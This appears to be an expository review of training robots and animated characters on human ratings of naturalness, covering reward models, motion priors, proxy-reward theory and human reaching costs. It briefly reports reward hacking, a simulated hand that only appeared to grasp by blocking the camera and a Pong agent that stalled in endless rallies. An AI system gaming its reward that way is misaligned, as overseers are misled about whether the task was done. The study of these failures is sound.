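# Do Judgments of Human-Likeness Track Efficiency and Safety, or Only Resemblance?

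## How judgments that a movement looks natural are used to train machines

Engineers who build animated characters and humanoid robots often want them to move in a way that people accept as natural. Nobody has a formula for naturalness, so the engineers ask people to judge it. For example, a rater compares two clips of the same walking figure. In one clip the feet slide a little at every step and the trunk trembles, while in the other each foot stays where it lands. The rater picks the second clip as more natural. After several thousand such choices, a program can fit a scoring formula to the answers, and engineers can train the character or robot to raise its score.

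A human-likeness judgment is an observer's rating or choice based on how natural or human a movement looks. Such judgments appeal partly because people walk without much effort and seldom fall, so a machine that moves like them might also save energy and be safe to have around. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) wrote in *AMP*, a paper on simulated characters whose method roboticists have since adopted, that "natural motions implicitly encode important properties, such as safety and energy efficiency". Even if that is true of the motions, a machine trained to look like them may not be safe or efficient.

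### From choices to a score

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanTracker*, collected choices of this kind for humanoid robots. They had four control programs make a simulated robot copy the same recorded human movements. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics then compared the results in pairs, in clips of up to five seconds, and answered "left", "right", "similar" or "cannot compare". They first checked whether either robot had failed to finish the movement or lost its balance. If neither had, they compared jitter, sliding feet, consistency of locomotion and the naturalness of the whole body, in that order.

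A choice tells which clip is better and leaves open by how much. The usual way from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each clip a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose clip A has a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, meaning that about 73 in 100 raters should pick A. If the difference were 3, about 95 should pick A, and if the scores were equal, about 50 should.

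In practice the scores are unknown and must be learned. A neural network takes in data about a movement and outputs a score, and training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total penalty and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so less expected choices affect the scores more. Researchers call the trained network a reward model because its output can serve as the reward for training another system.

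These scores have no natural zero, because adding 100 to all of them leaves their differences, and so the predictions, unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, then with enough data and a flexible enough network the fit finds those probabilities for the kinds of pairs that raters compared. If no such set exists, as when most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit finds the nearest approximation that the formula allows. In both cases the result summarizes the raters' choices, so it reflects energy or force only to the extent that these influenced the raters.

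On pairs held back from training, the reward model of Liu and colleagues agreed with the raters 90.8% of the time, averaged over four families of movement. Choosing the clip with lower jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, which is low in smooth movement) matched the raters 72.3% of the time, and choosing the one with smaller joint-angle error relative to the recording matched them 80.5% of the time. Guessing would match them 50% of the time. The model predicts these raters well, but they were specialists told to put balance first. A rater who rejects a clip because the robot topples is reporting a mechanical failure, which is useful information whether or not any theory about human movement holds. When both robots stay up, raters choose on lower-priority criteria, and those choices are hard to interpret. So far the team uses the score to grade controllers and leaves training on it to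 future work. MotionCritic is a reward model of the same family for animated human figures.

### The backflip of 2017

In the best-known early success, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, landing upright each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that this took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. While Hopper tried out movements and adjusted its behaviour to raise the predicted reward, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from those attempts, and the reward model learned from the answers. The person therefore kept judging Hopper's current behaviour, including any odd habits the current reward model had encouraged.

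A reward for the backflip can be written by hand, though people often retell the story as if nobody could write one. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports in a footnote that the researchers spent two hours writing such a reward. It worked, but the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human comparisons. Using comparisons also saved time, but the difference in elegance was itself judged by eye.

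Two details of the project bear on what a person can teach a machine by watching it. The standard versions of these simulated tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, as a rough proxy for effort. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torques, so it would misrepresent human preferences. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

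Most of the raters in that project judged progress on a task, such as which robot got further to the right, but preference learning works the same way whatever question the raters are asked. According to *MAPL* (2026), a paper on training robots to walk, it remains relatively unexplored for legged locomotion because a good gait has to satisfy several aims at once. Some groups have begun to replace human raters with pretrained models.

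### Learning from recordings instead of raters

The other common method uses no raters. It trains a character or robot with a motion prior, a signal that rewards it for moving like recorded people or animals.

It descends from a method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Earlier work had imitated an expert in two steps. The first was to find a cost function, a formula that gives each possible movement a number for the mover to minimize, under which the expert's behaviour came out best. The second was to train a machine to minimize that function. Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost function may take any form, with no form favoured over another, these two steps produce a machine that meets the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert does. If imitation is the only goal, one can therefore train the machine to match the expert directly.

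Peng and colleagues turned the idea into a motion prior. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded movement from the character's own. It receives two successive moments of movement and should put out +1 for a recording and −1 for the character. With D for its output, the character earns

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

The character receives a reward of 1 for a movement that the discriminator scores as fully like a recording, 0.75 for one it scores at zero, and nothing for one it scores as the character's own. As the character improves, the discriminator trains on its more convincing imitations. A separate reward covers the task, such as reaching a target, and Peng and colleagues gave the two rewards equal weight.

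The discriminator's inputs are the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet, but not forces or energy. The reward therefore measures how closely a movement resembles the way people typically move, regardless of what that way achieves. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the method used 18 seconds of an actor playing a zombie to produce a character that shambles toward its goal, and the shambling earned style reward just as a brisk walk would have with other recordings. In another, the recordings contained only walking, and the character kept walking when the target speed called for a run, so it missed the target. Its task score was 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.90 when the recordings included walking, jogging and running.

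Motion priors are now routine in humanoid robotics. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people evading things to steer a dodging robot toward movements intended to be natural and dynamically feasible. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, object that such priors imitate the geometry of movement but do not directly control momentum or contact forces, so they train their discriminator on those quantities instead.

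Some researchers now replace the discriminator with a generative model trained beforehand on human motion. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) take the last fifth of a second of the robot's movement, add noise to it, use the model to restore it to something a person might have done, and reward the robot for being close to the restored version. They also give the model the state of the task, because a well-formed tennis swing at the wrong moment looks natural but misses the ball.

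### What a movement costs

A substantive objective, unlike resemblance, is a property of a movement that one can measure without asking how it looks. Energy use is the standard example, and others are accuracy, physical feasibility and risk of harm. The usual measure of a living body's energy use is metabolic cost, which physiologists mostly estimate from oxygen consumption. To compare bodies of different sizes, researchers use the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance travelled. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, compute it for a robot by adding up the mechanical work at every joint, positive or negative, and dividing by mass × gravity × distance. A 33-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 0.45 does about 146 joules of joint work for each metre it walks.

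A cost function matters because a body can do the same task in many ways. A humanoid robot with 30 joints that has to put its hand on a ball has 30 joint angles to set but only three coordinates to match, the ball's position in space, so countless movements will work. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics for finding the movement that does the task with the lowest value of some cost function.

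Inverse optimal control, known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, works back from observed movements to a cost function that they would minimize. *Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action*, a review article for computer scientists, describes how roboticists applied it to the paths people take when they walk. More than 1,500 recorded paths from seven people were very similar from trial to trial and from person to person. The researchers assumed that the paths minimize some cost and that a person and a robot obey the same equations of motion. They also chose in advance the terms from which to build the cost. On that basis, they could compute a cost function and have a humanoid robot minimize it.

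Nobody training a robot on naturalness ratings writes these assumptions down. But anyone who expects the ratings to make the robot efficient or safe must assume something very similar, and must also assume that raters can see the relevant differences in movement.

### Four links between looking natural and moving well

The inference from "people find this natural" to "this machine moves well" has four links, and different kinds of evidence test each.

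Copying human movement can make a machine move near-optimally by some measure only if people themselves move that way, rather than merely out of habit. The evidence comes from experiments that measure how people reach, walk and run, often after changing the conditions so that their old way of moving is no longer optimal. Optimality is a common working hypothesis in this field, but some researchers dispute it. *Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action* closes with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's question of whether optimal control helps to explain motor behaviour or is "a misdirection".

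Observers must also be able to see what makes the movement good. They cannot see torque, as Christiano and colleagues recognized, but they may notice signs that accompany it, such as a stiff knee or a hurried step. Researchers have examined this link by altering a figure's movement and recording what viewers notice, and by comparing observers' rankings with measured effort.

The same cost function and the same best movement must also apply to the machine's body and task. This can fail even if people judge human movement perfectly. Choi and colleagues point out that transferring a human walk to a robot matches joint angles between bodies with different limb masses and motors. Human legs also store and return energy in their tendons, which measures of a robot's motor work do not include. Walks that look similar therefore need not use similar amounts of energy. *GaitSpan* (2026), on robots that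 progress from walking to running, concludes that human-looking motion is not necessarily optimal for a robot, although motion priors have lowered energy use in some trials. Only tests in simulation and on real robots can establish how often human-looking motion is not optimal.

Finally, the learning method has to recover the cost from the data it gets. Mathematical results like those of Pukdee and colleagues and of Ho and Ermon show what a method could recover under ideal conditions. To find out what happens in practice, researchers can compare the scores of reward models already trained on human choices with physical measurements. Recovering only part of the cost can lead to poor behavior. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, it captured just part of the real aim. The resulting player sometimes avoided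 losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

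## What a preference for human-like movement can reveal in theory

A programmer who writes a cost function for a walking robot will probably include energy use and falls. She may forget that the foot has to clear a stone the robot has not detected, or that the robot may have to stop within one step when a child runs in front of it. People have dealt with such requirements since they learned to walk, stumbling when they got them wrong, and natural selection has shaped their legs over a far longer time. Human movement may therefore be tuned to requirements that nobody has written down. If so, a robot that moves like a person may meet those requirements even if its designers never listed them.

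The best case for training machines on human-likeness judgments is that human behaviour can reflect considerations missing from a designer's list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, maximizing a reward that omits some relevant features can have arbitrarily bad results (described in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how researchers fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips. Travellers had traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, so nobody had to set the weights by hand. Recommendations based on the fitted function improved route quality by 16–24%.

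Those recommendations went to travellers much like the ones who had made the trips, so the argument needs further conditions before it applies to a robot. A requirement can shape human movement only if people who ignored it suffered for it, often enough and in conditions like today's. It must also leave some trace that a rater can see or a discriminator can measure, and the robot must be able to meet it by moving the same way. Some requirements apply only to people. If people land softly to protect their cartilage, a robot that copies them takes on the drawbacks of a soft landing without this benefit, because it has no cartilage.

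Evolution is also a doubtful substitute for a designer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider whether behaviour that looks irrational now might have been optimal in ancestral environments. They reply that inferring people's goals this way would require human goals to be roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

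### Two optimal step rates

Suppose that people walk most cheaply at 1.8 steps per second and that a certain robot, which has shorter legs, walks most cheaply at 2.2. Raters like a walk better the closer it comes to the human rate. With f for the number of steps per second, let

rating = −(f − 1.8)²

excess energy = (f − 2.2)²

In this illustrative example, a robot's human-likeness rating peaks at 1.8 steps per second, and its energy use is lowest at 2.2. Excess energy is what the robot uses above that minimum. If training moves the robot from 1.4 to 1.6 steps per second, its rating rises from −0.16 to −0.04 and its excess energy falls from 0.64 to 0.36. If training moves it from 1.9 to 2.1, its excess energy falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but its rating also falls, from −0.01 to −0.09. Any small change that improves one measure also improves the other below 1.8 and above 2.2, but worsens the other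 between those rates.

Raters compare two clips whose step rates may differ widely. They prefer the faster step rate if the midpoint between the two is below 1.8, but the faster one uses less energy if the midpoint is below 2.2. They therefore prefer the clip that uses more energy exactly when the midpoint falls between 1.8 and 2.2. How often that happens depends on which clips they see. The following table assumes that every step rate in the stated range is equally likely.

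| Step rates in the clips | Pairs on which rating and energy agree | Correlation of rating with energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.8 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 1.0 to 3.0 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 0% | −0.88 |

A team that checked its raters only on clips from early, clumsy controllers might find the agreement in the top row and conclude that people can see energy use, but the raters in this example see only how far the step rate is from 1.8 steps per second. Training on their score would still help a robot that starts at 1.2, because moving to 1.8 would cut its excess energy from 1.00 to 0.16. A robot that starts at 2.1 would also move to 1.8, and its excess energy would rise sixteenfold. If the engineers added an equally weighted direct reward for saving energy, the best compromise would be 2.0 steps per second, with an excess of 0.04.

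Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a theory on this dependence. They start from an ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy, and count a reward as a proxy for the true goal if the two correlate over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, they trained systems on such a proxy alone. Each time, the correlation broke down and the systems served the true goal less well than the base policy did.

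They also prove that training can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true goal if it subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. This is close to a formal version of the best case, in which a rating that correlates with efficiency in ordinary movement can improve efficiency as long as the robot stays near ordinary movement. In the example, the ratings qualify as a proxy for a robot that takes 1.0 to 1.8 steps per second, but not for one that already takes 1.8 to 2.2, because the correlation is negative in that range.

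### Many features at once

A real walk has many features, and training changes them together. One can picture each possible walk as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. At every point the rating has a gradient, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and the energy saving has a gradient of its own. Let θ be the angle between these two directions. A small change of size d along the rating's gradient then saves about

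d × G × cos θ

where G is the saving per unit of change in the best direction. At 0° the raters' favourite change is also the most economical one. At 60° it saves half as much as the best change of that size, at 90° it saves nothing, and beyond 90° it wastes energy. With step rate as the only feature, the angle is always either 0°, outside the two optima, or 180°, between them.

The example can be extended with a second feature, the height to which the foot lifts. Suppose that people and the robot have the same best height, and that h is the distance from it, in units that make it count as much as step rate. Then h² adds to the excess energy and subtracts from the rating. The robot starts at the right step rate for its body, 2.2, but with h at 0.8, so its excess energy is 0.64. The angle at the start is about 27°. Training on the ratings moves the robot in a straight line toward the human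 optimum, where the step rate is 1.8 and h is 0. Its excess energy falls to a low of 0.128 four-fifths of the way there, then rises to 0.16 by the end. The robot ends with a worse step rate but much less excess energy than it started with, because it has corrected a larger fault in foot height.

For costs with this round shape, the angle exceeds 90° only inside the circle whose diameter is the line between the two optima. With more features, the circle becomes a ball. A robot that moves badly in many ways is usually far outside it and gains from imitating people, but a well-tuned robot may be inside it and so may not gain.

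Karwowski and colleagues show that limits on what a machine can do can also bring the proxy and the true reward into conflict, even if the angle between them never changes. They describe behaviour by how often an agent takes each action in each situation, which makes both rewards constant directions in a space with flat boundaries. If training starts inside the boundaries and the angle is below 90°, the true reward always rises at first. When the behaviour hits a boundary, as when a knee can bend no further, training continues along the boundary, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. They found this rise and fall in 19.3% of about 30,400 runs in small simulated worlds.

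They also derive a rule for when to stop training. If the angle is at most θ, training should end once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its largest possible value. When θ is 30°, the threshold is half that value. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it is conservative, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the type and size of the world. Using it also requires knowing θ, the upper limit on the angle. For a walking robot, the direct way to find that limit is to measure energy use on a sample of movements, which engineers who rely on ratings hope to avoid.

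### Why the same walk fits many costs

The example took both formulas as given. An observer who sees only that people take 1.8 steps per second has to infer a formula, and many will fit. People might be minimizing (f − 1.8)², its square, or some lopsided function that is also lowest at 1.8. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify this as the central difficulty of their subject, because a large set of reward functions (cost functions with the sign reversed) makes the same observed behaviour optimal. The set even includes a constant reward, which makes all behaviours equally good. As a heuristic, they choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

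Which formula is right hardly matters while a person's legs stay the same, but it can matter a great deal when the body changes. Suppose an adult has 90-centimetre legs and one candidate cost is lowest at 1.8 steps per second for everybody. Under another, the best rate follows the leg's natural swing, so it varies inversely with the square root of leg length. Both give 1.8 for the adult. For a robot with 60-centimetre legs, the first still gives 1.8, but the second gives 2.2.

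Some of the freedom comes from how a reward spreads over time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can alter a reward without altering the best behaviour by choosing any function Φ of the situation and adding

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards with each time step into the future. If Φ is the height of the foot in centimetres and there is no discounting, the walker earns 10 points for lifting a foot 10 centimetres and loses 10 for putting it down. The bonus cancels over every full step, so it doesn't change which walk is best. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of addition to the reward may change the best behaviour.

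Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much freedom remains if the observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action a in each situation s. Their walker does not always choose the best action but chooses better ones more often, with a number λ for the amount of randomness. If π(a|s) is the frequency of action a, then every reward that explains the behaviour has the form

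reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the situations that follow)

and the function v can be anything. With 100 situations and 5 actions in each, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so they settle 4 numbers per situation, or 400 in all. The other 100 remain open.

More recordings of the same people in the same conditions do not close this gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that it persists however rich the data. Walking is continuous rather than divided into 100 situations, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous movement. It adds that a person's behaviour does not determine the reward for anything they never do.

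### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. A man who takes 1.8 steps per second may want to save energy and be good at it. He may also want to waste energy and be so bad at it that he always does the opposite, or he may have no goal and walk by fixed reflex.

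Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the silly ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that a man is trying to waste energy and failing is about as simple as the explanation that he is trying to save energy and succeeding. The explanation that he is following a fixed reflex is among the simplest of all. They argue that a realistic account, which includes a person's particular biases, would be longer. Watching the person in more environments need not help either, since each explanation can fit every new observation.

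An assumption from outside the behaviour helps, and researchers are better placed to make one about movement than about, say, voting. Physiologists can measure a walker's oxygen consumption at several step rates and see whether the usual rate uses the least energy. These measurements show how well people save energy, but not whether they are trying to, because an energy-efficient walk might result from a need for balance or comfort.

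*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the usual models of planning can be before the inferred goal becomes misleading. A method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. A common alternative assumes that people choose better actions more often. It still leads to the right optimal behaviour if, in every situation, people choose the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact frequencies. If walkers aim to save energy, for example, their most common step rate would have to be the one that uses the least energy. If habit keeps most people slightly below that rate, the method wrongly infers that the lower rate serves their goal best.

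### Carrying a learned cost to another body

Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) start from this point and find that most kinds of data, despite their ambiguity, determine the reward well enough to compute optimal behaviour in the environment where the data were collected. This result may not carry over to a robot, because its body differs from a human's and its pushes and steps have different results.

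Two rewards that explain a person's movement equally well can train a robot differently. Suppose that when a person pushes off hard, the foot slips 10% of the time. One candidate reward gives −10 for a slip and 0 for a firm hold, so a hard push is worth −1 on average. Another gives +80 for a slip and −10 for a hold, which also averages −1. The person behaves identically under both. A robot whose foot slips half the time gets −5 on average for a hard push under the first reward and +35 under the second, so training on the second would teach it to slip.

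Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the two bodies respond differently. For any values assigned to the robot's actions there, some reward that fits the human behaviour perfectly will produce those values. Skalse and Abate later showed that even a slight difference between the bodies is enough to leave candidate rewards as far apart as their distance measure allows. These are worst cases, and they require rewards that depend on outcomes such as a slip. An engineer would reject the second reward because nobody wants to slip, which is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

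Ratings have an advantage here over recordings of behaviour. A rater who compares a clip of a slip with a clip of a firm hold will pick the hold, which rules out the second candidate. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of short fragments leave less uncertainty about the reward than any other common data source they examined. These comparisons determine the reward for everything that can physically happen in the environment, but only in an ideal case with unlimited comparisons of fragments of every length, down to single moments, and raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Raters who never erred would reveal less, because their choices would give only the order of the clips and not how much better one is than another. The reward for movements that the human body cannot make, such as bending a knee backwards, also stays undetermined unless raters see a robot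 make them.

But even perfect recovery gives only the raters' own standard. In the example of the two step rates, that standard is −(f − 1.8)², so a robot that maximizes it takes 1.8 steps per second.

### Data that narrow the candidates

Observing people with different bodies is the most direct way to distinguish cost functions that make the same predictions for one body. The two candidates for step rate both fit an adult with 90-centimetre legs, but for 80-centimetre legs one predicts 1.80 steps per second and the other 1.91. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people pursue the same reward and their actions have sufficiently different effects, their behaviour together determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Comparing people who weigh the future differently can also identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple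 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers several experts with the same goal.

The differences have to be large enough to measure. For 88-centimetre legs, the second candidate predicts 1.82, and ordinary step-to-step variation could hide the difference from 1.80. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their equations, in which small measurement errors can cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar.

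The goal also has to stay the same while the body changes, and the analyst has to know what else changed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If experimenters put heavy boots on a walker and she slows down for fear of tripping, a model that doesn't account for her fear will attribute her slower pace to the energy she uses to walk in the boots.

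Changing the task works in a similar way. Researchers who study reaching often build a cost function from several terms, such as joint speed and joint torque. When given a load to carry, a person who minimizes joint speed has no reason to take a different path, but one who minimizes torque may. Recovering the weights of these terms from recordings can be very sensitive to noise, however. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report that with one popular method a very small amount of noise can produce completely different weights. That method measures how far the recorded movement violates the mathematical conditions for an optimum. Their own method looks for weights whose optimal movement is close to the recording, and it withstood very large amounts of noise in simulated reaching. Some of the ambiguity in published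 cost functions may therefore come from the fitting rather than the movements.

With raters, the equivalent step is to vary one feature at a time. Suppose that they score a clip as

a × smoothness + b × economy

and that in the available clips the two features always rise and fall together by equal amounts. Their choices then determine only the sum of a and b. A reward model may put all the weight on smoothness and still predict every answer. Now show the raters pairs that differ by one unit of smoothness and use the same energy. If 73% pick the smoother clip, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a = 1. If they split evenly on pairs that differ only in economy, b is zero, and the raters never cared about energy. Physics limits how far one can take this. Walking speed is step rate times step length, so nobody can change the step rate alone without also changing the speed.

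Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided each resolves something the other does not. For human-likeness judgments, the most useful combination may be ratings of the same movements on different bodies. Experimenters could show raters the same range of step rates on a figure with 90-centimetre legs and on one with 60-centimetre legs. If the raters' favourite stays at 1.8 for both, they are judging closeness to an adult's walk, and more such answers will not bring a short-legged robot nearer to 2.2. If their favourite rises to 2.2 for the shorter legs, they may be allowing for the body, and a reward model that receives leg length as an input could learn to do the same. But they may instead be remembering how children walk. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would need a change that raters have never seen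 on a person, such as a heavy motor at each ankle.

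## Which costs people minimize when they reach

Human-likeness judgments can carry information about a movement's cost only if people keep some cost low when they move. Researchers have tested this for longest in reaching, because the goal is simple and a person can repeat the movement hundreds of times while a robot records the hand's motion and pushes against it.

When people move a hand from one point on a table to another, the hand follows a nearly straight line. Its speed rises to a single peak near the middle of the movement and then falls, so a graph of speed against time is bell-shaped. Berret, Darlot and colleagues (2008), in *The Inactivation Principle*, note that these features persist when the load, distance or speed changes.

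People also take longer to reach small targets. Fitts's law gives the time as

time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance / target width)

where a and b are constants for the person and the task. Each halving of the target's width adds the same amount of time, b. Shrinking a target from 4 centimetres to 2 therefore slows a reach by as much as shrinking it from 2 to 1.

The hand slows on tight curves as well. In drawing movements, its speed is roughly

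speed = K × (radius of the curve)^(1/3)

so a bend with one eighth of the radius halves the speed. Researchers call this the two-thirds power law, because the rate at which the hand turns grows with the two-thirds power of the curvature.

People could do these tasks in other ways, such as by moving the hand to its target along an arc or in three separate bursts. Several theories explain the regularities by proposing that people minimize a cost. Perception experiments can test whether onlookers notice the regularities.

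### Smoothness of the hand

Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The Coordination of Arm Movements*, proposed that people move the hand as smoothly as possible. Their cost is the squared jerk of the hand, added up over the movement:

cost = ∫ [(jerk in x)² + (jerk in y)²] dt

Sideways motion adds to this cost without bringing the hand nearer to the target, so the best path is a straight line. Along that line, the calculus of variations requires the sixth derivative of position to be zero, which makes position a fifth-degree polynomial in time. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, and six conditions determine them: the starting point, the end point, and zero speed and zero acceleration at both ends. With D for the distance, T for the duration and s for the fraction of the time that has passed, the result is

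position = D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

speed = 30 × (D/T) × s² × (1 − s)²

In a 30-centimetre reach lasting 0.65 seconds, for example, the hand has covered 3.1 centimetres after a quarter of the time, 15 after half and 26.9 after three quarters. Its speed peaks at 87 centimetres per second, 1.875 times the average of 46.

That ratio of 1.875 is the same for every distance and duration, so it is easy to check. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, measured an average of 1.97 when people pointed at a vertical bar, which is close to the formula's value. But their subjects spent only 42% of the movement speeding up and the rest slowing down, whereas the formula predicts exactly half for each.

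Minimizing jerk also leaves some of the regularities unexplained. It correctly predicts that the hand follows a curved path and slows at the bend when it has to pass through a point off the straight line. But the formula takes no account of the target's size, so it cannot explain Fitts's law. It also cannot explain how long a reach takes. For a reach of distance D and duration T, the total squared jerk is 720 × D²/T⁵, so doubling the duration divides it by 32, and a person who minimized only jerk would reach as slowly as possible.

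### Torque, noise and feedback

Flash and Hogan's formula also ignores the arm, and gives the same path whether the hand is empty or holds a brick. Uno, Kawato and Suzuki proposed in 1989 that people instead avoid abrupt changes in the torques at the joints:

cost = ∫ [(rate of change of shoulder torque)² + (rate of change of elbow torque)²] dt

To find the movement that minimizes torque change, you need to know the arm's mass, the lengths of its segments and any outside force on the hand, because all of them affect the torques. Minimizing torque change gives realistic reaches on a table top, but in several cases it gives speed profiles with two peaks, which Berret and colleagues (2008) call unrealistic.

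In 1995, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan tested minimum torque change against a cost that depends on how the movement looks. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014) describe the experiment in *The cost of moving optimally* and later repeated it. The subject sees a dot instead of the hand, and a computer bends the dot's path sideways in the middle of the reach. The dot is accurate at the start and end of the reach, so the subject can ignore the distortion and still hit the target. The torques do not depend on the dot, so minimum torque change predicts no change in the hand's path. But subjects bent their real path the other way, which made the visible path straighter. Todorov and Jordan offered another explanation, in which the mismatch between expected and actual feedback alters the brain's internal model of the arm, and the path changes as a side effect.

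Harris and Wolpert began in 1998 from the noise in the nervous system. The signals that drive muscles vary at random, and they vary more when they are larger. Suppose that the random error has a typical size of k times the command. The variance of the hand's final position is then

variance = k² × Σ (command at time t)² × (effect of a unit command at time t on the final position)²

On this account people choose the commands that make the variance smallest. Smooth movement follows because squaring penalizes large commands. If k is 10%, a single command of 10 units has a typical error of 1 unit. Ten commands of 1 unit each have errors of 0.1, and since independent errors partly cancel, the total is only about 0.3. (For simplicity, this treats all the commands as having the same effect on the final position.)

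Minimum variance also explains Fitts's law, because a faster reach needs larger commands and so scatters more widely around the target. It explains why people slow down on curves, and it fits eye movements as well as arm movements. But Kistemaker and colleagues cite an experiment by Thoroughman and colleagues in which people learned to reach while a robot pushed on the hand, and their movements after learning fitted minimum jerk rather than minimum variance or minimum torque change. Experiments on aiming under penalties test more directly whether people allow for the noise in their own movements.

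Todorov and Jordan's theory of optimal feedback control, from 2002, does away with the planned path. At each moment the brain estimates the state of the arm from the senses and from the commands it has just sent, and computes the next command from that estimate. The rule for computing commands is the one that minimizes

cost = average of (final error)² + r × Σ (command)²

where r sets how much accuracy is worth in effort. Because every correction takes effort and adds noise, the best rule corrects an error only if it threatens the goal. If something knocks the hand sideways early in a reach, it should head for the target from where it now is and not return to the old line.

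The theory therefore predicts that people will be consistent where the task demands it and variable elsewhere. The vertical bar tests this, because touching it at any height counts as a success. Berret and colleagues (2011) found that the finger's end point varied along the bar with a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres, about three times as much as in the direction toward and away from it. But subjects used only about 5% of the length they could reach, so something besides success guided them, which the effort term could explain. Mistry, Theodorou and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints*, argue that the cost must include the shape of the path as well as accuracy and effort.

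### Different formulas, nearly the same reach

These accounts make very similar predictions for an ordinary reach across a table. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) computed the best 30-centimetre reach in 0.65 seconds under several formulas and compared the resulting speed profiles with the usual bell-shaped profile. The correlation was 0.99 for a formula for metabolic energy, 0.98 for squared torque change and 0.82 for squared muscle activation. Minimum variance also gave a similar bell shape. Kistemaker and colleagues found the same for the path when they minimized jerk, torque change and several measures of muscle force and activation in a detailed model of the arm. Each produced a slight leftward curve like the one right-handed people make.

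In an early pilot described in *Energy Optimization in Reaching Movements*, Kistemaker and Gribble searched for the path that uses the least muscle energy. They ran the search 16 times, simulating about 320,000 reaches each time. The average of the ten best results closely matched the path their one subject took. They did not conclude that the subject was saving energy, since the match was "compatible with any controller that adequately predicts such movement paths".

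With a human arm in ordinary conditions, a human reach is close to optimal for many costs at once, so someone who wants a robot to copy people might welcome this ambiguity. When the arm or the conditions change, the formulas give different optimal movements.

### Energy and smoothness together

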